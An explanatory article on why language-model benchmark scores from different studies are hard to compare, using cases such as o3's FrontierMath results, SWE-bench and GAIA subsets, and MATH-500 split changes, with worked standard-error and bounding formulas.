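# Why benchmark numbers from different studies are hard to compare

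## What goes into a benchmark score

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring answers. Developers and outside testers run language models on benchmarks and usually report a single score, the percentage of answers counted as correct. Buyers, journalists and regulators then compare these scores to judge which model is stronger. The comparison is valid only if everyone reporting a score on a benchmark ran the same test, and often they did not. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that the US standards agency issued in early 2026, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

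OpenAI's model o3 received two very different scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI built from hundreds of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that existing models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath and that o3, "in aggressive test-time compute settings", solved over 25%. (Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers, rather than during training.) OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Epoch AI tested the released model and published a score of about 10% on 18 April. OpenAI's December announcement also contained a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's, according to a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana reposted.

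Both scores are now out of date. OpenAI no longer offers o3 in ChatGPT, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* replaced the old problems in June 2026 after errors turned up in 42% of them. The case is still worth examining because so many things changed between the two scores.

Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, lists three possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it act as an agent, with its tools, prompts and stopping rules. It might also have used more test-time compute. Finally, the difference might come from the problems, since OpenAI ran a set of 180 dated November 2024 and Epoch AI ran a set of 290 dated February 2025.

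The model had changed as well. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, tested o3 both in December and after release. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed these were different models, and that the public version did not have the computing available to the December one. On ARC-AGI-1, the December model scored 76% at its lower compute setting and 88% at its higher one, while the released model scored 41% on low and 53% on medium. The same organisation ran both tests on the same benchmark, so a change of model and compute can evidently lower a score this much on at least one benchmark. How much of the fall carries over to FrontierMath is unknown. OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained the December model on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, and the model may have had no similar advantage on the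 mathematics problems.

The change of problems may explain much of the gap between o3's 10% and 25% scores on FrontierMath, or none of it, but it can't explain the whole gap unless luck between runs also contributed. The benchmark grew in stages, and systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath* lists sets of 119, 147, 180, 197 and finally 300 problems. Epoch AI made ten of the 300 public and left them out of its run, so its 10% score means that o3 solved 29 of the remaining 290. Suppose, very generously, that all 180 early problems were kept in the final set, that they included the 29 solved problems and the ten public ones, and that o3 would have solved those ten too. It would then have solved 39 of the 180, or 22%, which is still below 25%.

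The published information doesn't show how much each of the four causes contributed to the difference of 15 percentage points. Measuring that would require runs that change one thing at a time, such as the released o3 in OpenAI's scaffold, or the December model on the 290 problems. The public accounts contain no such runs, and Epoch AI states that it had no part in OpenAI's runs. Even with such runs, the contributions might not add up to 15 points, because the causes can interact. For example, extra computing helps a model more when its scaffold lets it check its work.

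OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller model already available to the public, scored 32% on the first attempt with a Python tool, but Epoch AI measured 11%. The essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares the two figures and quotes Epoch AI's admission that "We lack full insight into their methods." Its author later added a remark by Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, that OpenAI had obtained its results with drastically longer reasoning time than users get. Compute therefore probably affected the o3 result too, though the remark doesn't show by how much.

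OpenAI's relationship to the benchmark drew another kind of suspicion. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, had access to the statements and solutions apart from a holdout of 50. That access let OpenAI run the private benchmark itself, but nobody has shown that it raised the score.

Scores can change even after publication. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's launch post for its Astra model. The post's score for a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, was 87.8% in the early afternoon, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day.

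### The parts of a score

An invented benchmark called Dates helps show where such differences arise. It has 1,000 questions like "In what year did the Battle of Waterloo take place?", each answered with a year. A single question or task in a benchmark is called an *item*.

The *split* is the division of a dataset into parts for training, development and testing. Dates has 600 items for training, 200 for development and 200 for testing. If a team tunes its prompts on the development items and then reports its score on those same items, that is a development score, even if it appears in the paper only as "accuracy on Dates". A *subset* is the part of the test items that a study ran. If a team with little money runs only the first 50 of the 200, and the file is ordered from recent events back to antiquity, its score measures accuracy only on modern history.

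Benchmarks also change while keeping their names. A *version* is a benchmark's items, settings and grader as they stood on a given date. If the maintainers of the Dates benchmark correct eight wrong answers and delete four ambiguous questions in March, scores from February and April belong to different versions.

A score also depends on the *harness*, the code that sends items to a model, collects the answers and has them scored. One harness for Dates might send only the question and cut the reply off after ten words, while another tells the model to reason first and put the year on the last line. A model that needs to reason its way to a date will do worse with the first harness. A scaffold can change the task more. If it gives the model a search engine and twenty steps to use it, the model no longer has to remember anything, so Dates becomes a test of looking things up.

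The *counting rule* determines how several attempts at one item are combined into one result. Say a model answers the Waterloo question three times, with 1814, 1815 and 1815. It gets 0 if only the first attempt counts, 1 if any success in three attempts counts, and two thirds if the attempts are averaged. This choice alone can change a score by more than everything in dispute over o3. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 29% for a single run and 46% if success in any of 32 runs counts.

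The last component is the *grader*, which determines whether an answer counts as correct. It can be exact matching, unit tests (small programs that check whether code works), a person, or a language model, which is called a *judge* in this role. If the reply is "June 1815" and the answer key has "1815", exact matching marks the reply wrong, though a sensible person would mark it right. A judge will probably accept it too, but may also accept some answers that a person would not.

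### What a score estimates

Each of these choices helps define what a benchmark score measures, and two scores are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. The share of history dates that a model recalls on its first attempt without tools is a different quantity from the share it can find with a search engine in three attempts, so the two can't be compared, however carefully each is measured. In the release post for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that o4-mini with a Python interpreter scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and added that readers should not compare this result with those of models that had no tools.

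A benchmark score is an estimate because the items are nearly always a sample. These 200 dates, for example, are meant to show how well a model knows dates in general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The score on the sample then estimates the average score over the population, much as a poll of a thousand voters estimates the vote.

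Readers easily confuse two claims about a benchmark result. The first, "A scored higher than B in these runs," is about the past, and anyone with the records can check it by counting. The second, "A is better than B at this kind of task," is an inference to items that nobody ran. A more modest claim, that A would score higher again on the same items, falls between the two. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separately estimate benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions.

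The score alone does not justify the inference to new items. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists conditions for this inference, including that the evaluation data be independent of the model. A model trained on the 200 test items of Dates can score very well on them but get few other dates right. Another condition is having enough items, and there is a formula for this.

### Chance error and systematic difference

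The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in a score. For items that are simply right or wrong, with a share p correct out of n items, Miller gives it as

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. The table works this out for three sizes of benchmark. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, has 198 items, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, has 500.

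| Items (n) | Standard error at a score of 50% | Standard error at a score of 80% | 95% interval around 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 7.3 points | 32% to 68% |
| 198 | 3.6 points | 2.8 points | 43% to 57% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 1.8 points | 46% to 54% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, because n is under a square root. The formula is also a large-sample approximation and fails for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 30 out of 30, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though 30 items are too few to determine the model's accuracy exactly.

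These errors are large compared with the differences people argue about. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and sampling temperatures (which control how random a model's answers are), and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, this difference was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same implementation varied about as much. The 15-point gap in o3's scores is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of problems, since the standard error is about 3.2 points for 25% on 180 problems and 1.8 points for 10% on 290.

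A benchmark score depends partly on chance, because the benchmark's builders might have picked other items and the model might answer the same items differently if asked again. Miller works through a case in which difficulty is spread evenly, from items the model never gets right to items it always does. In that case, a third of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from the choice of items and two thirds from the model's inconsistency. Asking each item several times and averaging the results reduces only the model's part. For 198 items, the standard error is 3.6 points when the score is used to estimate how good the model is at this kind of task, and 2.9 points when it is used to estimate only how well the model does on these particular items.

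The formula also assumes that the items are independent. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, so a model that misreads a passage tends to get several items wrong together. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Using more items reduces chance error but not systematic differences, which arise when the conditions of measurement shift the score in the same direction every time. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers on Dates are correct but exact matching rejects them for their formatting. The score is then 5 points too low whether the model is tested on 50 items or 5,000. With 5,000 items the standard error is under one point, and the narrow interval can make the score look more accurate than it is.

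Epoch AI listed a FrontierMath score of 10%, plus or minus 2, for a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The connection to the model kept failing on 21 of the 290 problems, even after ten or more retries, and Epoch AI marked these as incorrect. This could only lower the score, by as much as 7 points if the model would have solved all 21, and the "plus or minus 2" does not cover that.

When two teams test two models, the difference between their published scores is therefore a sum:

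A's score in study 1 − B's score in study 2 = the gap between A and B under study 1's conditions + the shift in B's score from study 2's conditions to study 1's + chance error

Suppose model A scores 62% in one paper and model B scores 58% in another. If the scaffold in A's study would have raised B's score to 65%, then A is 3 points behind B under those conditions, and the 7-point shift makes A appear 4 points ahead. The standard error accounts only for chance variation, not for this shift. Readers can't see the shift in the two scores, so they have to estimate its size from what the papers report about items, version, setup and grader.

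A *within-suite comparison* uses scores that one team produced by running all the models on the same items with the same settings and grader. This removes most of the shift and allows a paired comparison, item by item. A *cross-study comparison* uses scores that different teams produced separately, so the shift remains.

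## Which questions were asked: scores on part of a benchmark

Studies that report scores on the same benchmark often test models on different sets of items, so this is the first thing to check when comparing their scores. The reasons are mostly practical, and one is cost. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a Princeton University leaderboard that uses 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, lists $464 for a run with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $1,600 for a run with Claude Opus 4.1. At the same price per task, a run on all 500 would cost ten times as much.

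Testers sometimes leave out items that don't run reliably on their machines. In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a code repository and a description of a problem, edits the code, and passes if the repository's unit tests then succeed. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, they don't run reliably on its infrastructure. Typically, the tests need network access or the repository clashes with the software versions the task specifies.

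Many research agents handle only text, so their developers leave out questions with pictures. Access can also be a problem. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion*, wanted to put some 2,000 questions to Grok DeeperSearch, a commercial research agent, but their budget and the product's daily limit did not allow it.

### How far missing items can move a score

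Let f be the share of a benchmark's items that a study left out. The score on the whole benchmark is a weighted average of the score on the subset and the score the model would have got on the excluded items:

full score = (1 − f) × subset score + f × score on excluded items

Subtracting the subset score from both sides gives

full score − subset score = f × (score on excluded items − subset score)

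The error from using a subset depends on what share of the items the study left out and on how differently the model would have scored on them. If a study drops a tenth of the items, and the model would have scored 20 points lower on them than on the rest, the published score is 2 points too high.

Usually nobody knows the score on the excluded items, but it can't be below 0% or above 100%. Putting those extremes into the formula gives a lower bound on the full-benchmark score of (1 − f) × the subset score, and an upper bound that is higher by f. These bounds hold regardless of why the items are missing.

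Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and that Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. The table shows what a model that scored 75% on either subset could score on all 500.

| Tasks run | Left out | Solved, at a score of 75% | Lowest score on all 500 | Highest score on all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 477 (GPT-5) | 23 | 358 | 71.6% | 76.2% |
| 484 (Epoch AI's runs) | 16 | 363 | 72.6% | 75.8% |
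| 489 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 11 | 367 | 73.4% | 75.6% |

The intervals extend further below the score than above it because, if a model solves three quarters of the tasks it was tested on, failing all the missing tasks would lower its score more than solving them all would raise it.

In practice the effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI took GPT-5 Mini's results from the SWE-bench developers' leaderboard, removed the 16 tasks it excludes from its own runs, and found that the score went from 59.9% to 59.8%. By the formula above, GPT-5 Mini must have solved about 10 of those 16, about the same rate as on the other tasks. Epoch AI also found that 11 of the 16 had been solved in at least one earlier run. The effect would reach its maximum of 3.2 points only if a model solved every other task and none of these 16.

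That check covers Epoch AI's 16 tasks, but not necessarily OpenAI's 23. Even if GPT-5 would have scored 30 points lower on those 23 than on the rest, its overall score would drop by only 1.4 points. Exclusions of this size matter when two models are a point apart, but hardly matter when they are five points apart. The GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs share at least 466 tasks, so anyone with task-by-task results for both could remove this problem by comparing the models on the shared tasks alone. Anthropic avoided it in later releases by repairing the broken tasks and running all 500.

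### Text-only subsets

The same arithmetic gives a much worse result for GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wrote 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps, such as finding a clinical trial on a government website and reading off how many patients enrolled. Some come with an image, a spreadsheet or another file. Mialon and colleagues withheld the answers to 300 questions for a leaderboard and released the rest in full. They counted 166 public questions, but later papers report 165.

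Several developers of research agents use only the 103 text-only public questions. Cai, Lai and colleagues (2026) do this in *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report* and explain it in an appendix. Leaving out 62 of the 165 questions makes f almost 38%. An agent that scores 70% on the 103 questions has solved 72 of them, so its score on all 165 could be from 44% (72 solved) to 81% (134 solved). If the agent would score 20 points lower on the missing questions than on the text-only ones, its full score would be 7.5 points below its text-only score. For GPT-5's 23 missing tasks, the same 20-point gap would make a difference of 0.9 points.

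An agent that can't open images would score near the bottom of the range, while one with good file tools might do as well on the excluded questions as on the text questions. The text-only score is a good measure of how an agent handles text questions, but it can't replace a score on all of GAIA.

Published tables nevertheless put the two side by side. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran their system, NIS-Agent, on all 165 questions and listed its score with scores from other papers. A dagger marks three of the other papers' scores as text-only. Some of the rows are below, with the possible range added.

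| Agent | Underlying model | Items | GAIA score | Possible score on all 165 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS-Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| OWL | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| WebExplorer | Claude Sonnet 4 | 103 | 68.3% | 43% to 80% |
| BrowseMaster | DeepSeek-R1 | 103 | 68.0% | 42% to 80% |

Zhang and colleagues name WebExplorer among the systems that NIS-Agent outperforms. They may well be right, because WebExplorer would have to solve about 50 of the 62 missing questions to match NIS-Agent. But readers can't tell from the table how large the lead is. Zhang and colleagues ran all 165 questions, so they could have made a better comparison without any further runs by computing NIS-Agent's score on the 103 and printing it next to the others. They do at least warn the reader with a dagger, whereas Cai and colleagues copy other papers' GAIA scores into their table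 without indicating which set each one used.

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, also has a text-only subset, but a larger one. Cai and colleagues ran 2,158 of the 2,500 questions, leaving out just under 14%, and scored 51.7%. The full score could therefore be between 45% and 58%, and a score 20 points higher or lower on the missing questions would shift it by 2.7 points. Han and colleagues call their text-only version of the benchmark "HLE-Full", so the name alone doesn't show whether a score covers every question.

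### Random and selected subsets

The bounds allow for the worst, which is far too pessimistic if a study picked its items at random. In a random subset, the excluded items resemble the included ones on average, so only chance error remains. For a subset of n items from a benchmark of N, with a share p correct, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1))

The first factor is the usual formula for the standard error of a score. The second shrinks the error because the subset already contains part of the benchmark, and it reaches zero when the study runs every question.

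If a model scores 50% on 50 tasks chosen at random from 500, the standard error is 6.7 points, so its score on all 500 probably lies between 37% and 63%. The worst-case bounds, which assume that the model fails or solves all of the other 450 tasks, are 5% and 95%. If OpenAI had dropped its 23 tasks at random, the standard error at a score of 75% would have been only 0.4 points.

Random subsets of a few hundred items are often good enough. Zhang and colleagues tested NIS-Agent on 200 random questions from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. It scored 25.0%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. They list WebExplorer, which uses the same underlying model, at 12.2%. The choice of questions is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

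The formula describes how far the subset score may be from the score of the same run on the whole benchmark. It doesn't cover variation between runs of the same model, which can be large when there are few items. On *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, one agent using Claude Opus 4.1 attempted the same 50 tasks twice and scored 54% and 68%. The leaderboard shows the average, 61%, in third place. The 68% run alone would have tied for second, and the 54% run alone would have tied with three other entries for third.

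The claim that a subset was sampled at random also needs checking. The Princeton leaderboard describes its 50 tasks as a random subset, but EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_mini* page describes a 50-task version as "carefully selected" to match the full set in difficulty and test pass rates while needing 5 GB of storage instead of 130 GB. If EvalScope's description is right, the formula does not apply.

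A carefully chosen subset can predict full scores better than a random one. A designer who knows how earlier models did on every item can balance easy and hard items so that the subset closely reproduces those models' full scores. But the subset is then fitted to those models. If they all failed the same quarter of the items, there is no way to tell from their results which of those items are slightly too hard and which are nearly impossible. A new, stronger model may solve many of them, and the subset hasn't been tested on predicting the full score of such a model.

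Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared models' scores on a random subset of a benchmark with their scores on the full set. They planned to translate competition problems from MATH-500, itself a sample from an older benchmark called MATH, into 55 languages, and drew 100 problems to save money. First, they translated both the 100 and the full 500 into 14 languages and ran ten models on each set. The scores differed by 0.5 to 4.2 points, with an average difference of 2.3. Only one pair of models, adjacent in the ranking, swapped places. They concluded that the 100 problems were an acceptable proxy for the full set.

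For ranking models that all took the same 100 problems, the conclusion is reasonable. It does not make a score on the 100 interchangeable with a score on the 500. Eight of the ten models scored higher on the smaller set, which suggests that the draw happened to favour somewhat easier problems. The two models that swapped places show the consequence:

| Model | MATH-500 | MATH-100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.3% | 68.7% |
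| AceMath-7B-Instruct | 65.9% | 70.1% |

If one paper had reported AceMath's score on the 100 problems and another had reported DeepSeek's on the 500, AceMath would have appeared almost 3 points ahead. When both are scored on the 500, AceMath is more than a point behind. All ten shifts are within one standard error for a random draw of this size, so nothing went wrong with the sampling, but 100 problems are too few to settle differences of a few points.

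When a study selects items for a purpose, there is no general formula for the error, and even its direction can be hard to guess. SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified comes, has an official subset called SWE-bench Lite, which is cheaper to run and contains 300 of the 2,294 tasks. The selection kept the spread of difficulty similar but favoured self-contained bug fixes. That preference might raise the score of a model that is good at local repairs and bad at changes across many files. With 87% of the tasks missing, the bounds are too wide to be useful, since a model that scores 40% on Lite could score anywhere from 5% to 92% on the whole benchmark.

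Han and colleagues made the opposite kind of selection. They were building an agent that searches the web, but many questions in Humanity's Last Exam need reasoning more than searching. They therefore had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, sort the questions by whether they need a search, and drew 200 at random from those that do.

| System | Text-only questions | 200 search questions |
|---|---|---|
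| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.9% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a search tool | 21.6% | 20.0% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 21.1% | 14.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 26.6% | 29.1% |

Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a search tool adds less than a point to its score on the larger set but more than 11 points on the selected questions. Someone who saw only one of these results would misjudge how much the tool helps on the other set. Without the tool, Gemini scores over 12 points lower on the selected questions than on the larger set. That drop is far too large to be chance, since the standard error on 200 questions is about 2 points at that score.

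OpenAI Deep Research's rise of 2.5 points is weaker evidence, because it is less than one standard error and Han and colleagues seem to have taken the commercial products' scores on the larger set from published figures. The contrast with Gemini is still clear. A reader can't correct for the selection by adjusting every score by the same number of points, because one system scored 12 points lower on the 200 questions than on the larger set, while another scored no lower.

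### The mix of items

The choice of items can change which model scores higher, even when every item is sound. Suppose that, on the invented benchmark Dates, model A gets 80% of the modern dates right and 60% of the ancient ones, while model B gets 70% of each. The models tie if half the items are modern and half are ancient. If three quarters are modern, A leads by 75% to 70%, and if three quarters are ancient, A trails by 65% to 70%.

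*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) measured this effect with BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks, with every item labeled by subject, skill and cultural setting. The researchers built test sets of 1,000 items by drawing items at random, balancing them by subject, or copying the subject mix of one of two popular evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. They repeated each of these four methods 100 times and compared 15 models with downloadable weights.

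Changing the method moved a model's average score by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean, and by as much as 7.3 points for one model in Korean. In English, 53% of the comparisons between two methods for a given model showed a statistically significant change in its ranks. However, 100 repetitions are enough to detect quite small changes, and a leaderboard can keep its overall order despite many of them. The differences between individual subjects are larger, with nearly 30% of the pairs of models changing order between science questions and questions about art and sports.

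Benchmarks with similar names can cover different mixes of subjects. According to BenchHub's labels, more than half of MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, is about the humanities and social sciences, while 76% of its Korean counterpart, KMMLU, is about science, technology, engineering and mathematics. If a model does better on one than on the other, the cause may be the language or the subjects. A language model assigned the labels, and its subject labels matched the reference labels 87% of the time, but errors at that rate would not produce a difference this large.

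When a study reports its scores by category, readers can calculate the overall score for a different mix of questions. LoCoMo, for example, is a benchmark that tests whether AI systems remember long conversations. Eazo's *Benchmark Evaluation* page, from a vendor of memory software, counts 841 questions that need one fact, 282 that combine several, 321 about time and 96 that also need common sense. Mem0, another vendor, reports that its own product scores 92.3%, 93.3%, 92.8% and 76.0% on these categories, and 91.6% overall, which is the average over all questions. Averaging the four categories equally would give 88.6%, because the small, difficult common-sense category would then count as much as the large single-fact one.

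LoCoMo has a fifth category, which came up in a dispute between two companies in 2025. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) presented the company Mem0's memory system and compared it with competing approaches on LoCoMo. Zep, a competitor, objected to the 66.0% score the paper gave its product. In *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, Zep said that Mem0 had set up Zep's software wrongly, for example by treating both speakers in a conversation as one user, and that the correct score was 75.1%.

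The two companies asked the same questions. According to Zep, both had to leave out the fifth category because it lacked reference answers, and Mem0's later comparison of the products describes LoCoMo simply as a benchmark of 1,540 questions. Eazo puts the missing category at 446 questions, or 22% of the total. These questions have a false or missing premise, and a system should respond that the conversation contains no answer. A system that always produces an answer would do badly on them. Depending on how a system does on these questions, a score of 75.1% on the other 1,540 could mean anything from 58% to 81% on the full benchmark.

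Zep originally published a different score, which it withdrew because of a calculation mistake. It doesn't explain the mistake, but a tester who excludes a category can easily remove its questions from the total and leave its correct answers in the count. On LoCoMo, this could inflate a score by up to 29 points.

### Runs that fail

Items can also go missing during a run, when a connection drops or a server takes too long to respond. The tester can try again, mark the item wrong, or leave it out of the total. When Epoch AI tested a preview of Gemini 3 Pro on FrontierMath, it marked a problem wrong if the attempt never finished, as it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows what the scores would have been under other rules, based on counts of solved problems inferred from the rounded percentages. Tier 4 is a separate set of especially hard problems.

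| Model and problems | Failed | Marked wrong (as published) | Left out | If the model had solved them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 290 problems | 21 | 10% | 11% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 290 problems | 10 | 38% | 39% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 48 Tier 4 problems | 3 | 19% | 20% | 25% |

Leaving out the failed problems changes these scores by about a point, but it means scoring the model on a subset that is unlikely to be random. Models take longer on hard problems, which gives the connection more time to fail. If the failures are mostly hard problems, leaving them out makes the score too high, while marking them wrong can only make it too low. Marking a problem wrong is fair when the model itself caused the crash, for instance by writing a program that never stops.

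The rule for handling errors can differ between models in the same table. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4, it was short of time and sent Tier 4 problems with network errors or timeouts straight to scoring, which usually meant a mark of zero. This happened to 8 of the 48 problems. The published score of 2% means that Grok 4 solved one problem. Without the errors it could have solved up to nine, which would equal Gemini 3 Pro's 19%, but that is very unlikely because it solved at most one of the other 40. On the 290 easier problems, Epoch AI left one of Grok 4's failures unscored, because its rules at the time allowed up to 1% of a run to fail without a mark. It raised the allowance to 2% in November 2025, which is still smaller than the usual standard error.

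Epoch AI found a better solution for DeepSeek-V3.2, which it ran through a hosting company whose connection often failed. Epoch AI drew 100 of the 290 problems at random and retried each until it finished. The smaller sample has a larger standard error, up to about 4 points, but readers can calculate it, and no problem was dropped because it was hard.

If a paper doesn't state how many items its score covers, readers can sometimes work it out from the decimals. Cai and colleagues' GAIA score of 78.6% corresponds to 81 correct answers out of 103. It can't come from a single run on 165 questions, because 129 correct answers would give 78.2% and 130 would give 78.8%. WebExplorer's 68.3% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 103 or 165, so it is probably an average over several runs. The method works only for small sets. With 2,158 questions, every percentage to one decimal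 place matches some whole number of correct answers.

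## Which split and which version were used

Developers split a dataset into training and test questions so that they can test a model on questions it has not learned from. A model that had memorised the answers to the 600 training questions in Dates, an invented benchmark, would get all of them right, so only its score on the 200 test questions would show how well it could answer questions about other dates. Studies that each run a complete test set can still run different questions, because test sets change.

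A team can also inflate its published score by using the test set to choose among models. Suppose it builds 20 variants of a model, each of which would get 60% of such questions right in the long run, tries all 20 on the test questions and publishes the best score. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average almost two standard errors above the true value, so the team would publish about 66%. It can avoid this by choosing a variant on the 200 development questions and running only that one on the test questions.

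A test set can change because researchers move some of its items into the training set or make their own split, or because the maintainers revise the items but keep the name.

### Test items that moved into training

MATH is a dataset of 12,500 competition problems, which its creators split into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI changed that split in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They were training a reward model, which rates another model's solutions, using labels from people who had marked each step of a solution as right or wrong. As the project grew, they had to collect labels on several solutions to the same problem, and they worried that the reward model would overfit, or learn the peculiarities of the 7,500 training problems. They therefore moved 4,500 test problems into the training set, which brought it to 12,000. The remaining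 500 test problems became known as MATH-500.

The smaller test set by itself makes scores only slightly harder to compare. Lightman and colleagues drew the 500 problems uniformly at random, and the mix of subjects and difficulty levels resembles that of the full 5,000. Their best system scored 78.2% on the 500. At that level, the formula for random subsets gives a standard error of 1.8 points, so a model's score on the 500 is probably within 3.5 points of what it would get on all 5,000, if it had trained on none of them.

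The change in training data matters more. The 12,000 training problems include 90% of the old test set. If a model trained on them solves 95% of those problems and 70% of new ones, it will score 92.5% on the old 5,000-problem test set, a result that mostly reflects memory, and about 70% on the 500-problem set.

It is better to compare that 70% with an older model's score on the 5,000 problems, since each model is then tested only on problems kept out of its training. But the newer model was trained on 4,500 more problems, an increase of 60%, so a 5-point lead may come from a better training method or from the extra problems. The table lists the possible comparisons.

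| Model A | Model B | What a comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 7,500, scored on 5,000 | Trained on 7,500, scored on 500 | Which model or method is better, with about 2 points of extra chance error |
| Trained on 7,500, scored on 5,000 | Trained on 12,000, scored on 500 | Which finished model is better, but not which method |
| Trained on 7,500, scored on 5,000 | Trained on 12,000, scored on 5,000 | Nothing useful, because B trained on most of the test |
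| Trained on 12,000, scored on 500 | Trained on 12,000, scored on 500 | Which model or method is better |

Anyone who has model A's results for each problem can calculate its score on the 500 problems without running it again. Both models are then scored on the same test items, but their training data still differs, and only retraining one of them can remove that difference.

Using the table requires knowing what each model trained on, which readers don't know for most commercial models. A developer that never deliberately used the MATH problems may still have collected them from the web. Lightman and colleagues thought their own models' training text probably included some test problems, because several websites discuss them. They searched their mathematical training text for matching strings, but this misses reworded problems. They argued that any such exposure would affect all their methods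 about equally, so comparisons between the methods would still be mostly valid.

That argument is reasonable when the methods being compared start from the same underlying model, as theirs did. It also applies to *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, June 2026), which still uses the 500 problems and compares several training methods, starting each from the same base model. The argument fails for two models from different companies, because one may have trained on many more of the test problems than the other.

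This kind of exposure may raise scores a lot. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Models did better on the items most similar to their training text than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Part of the gap may be due to difficulty, since exercises that appear all over the web are probably also easy.

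### New splits and the order of models

A ranking of models on the usual split is partly due to chance if another split would have put them in a different order. Three studies from before the era of large language models tested whether rankings change with the split, and their results seem to disagree.

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, examined part-of-speech taggers, which label each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. For almost two decades, researchers had compared taggers on one standard split of a collection of newspaper articles, and each new tagger had achieved the best score so far. Gorman and Bedrick retrained several taggers on that split and reproduced the published ranking. They then retrained and tested them on 20 random splits of the same data, and some of the rankings no longer held reliably.

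Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018), in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, found larger changes. They tested models that classify items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The usual training set has only 20 labelled items per class, or 140 in total for Cora, a popular dataset of papers in seven classes. They trained four well-known designs on 100 random splits, with 20 random starting points for each. Different splits produced very different rankings. When they tuned all the models equally, simpler designs could beat more elaborate ones.

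In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested existing image classifiers, unchanged, on a new set of photographs. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and dozens of published classifiers already had scores on its test images. Recht and colleagues gathered 10,000 new photographs, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in largely the same order, and a lead on the old images usually became a slightly larger lead on the new ones.

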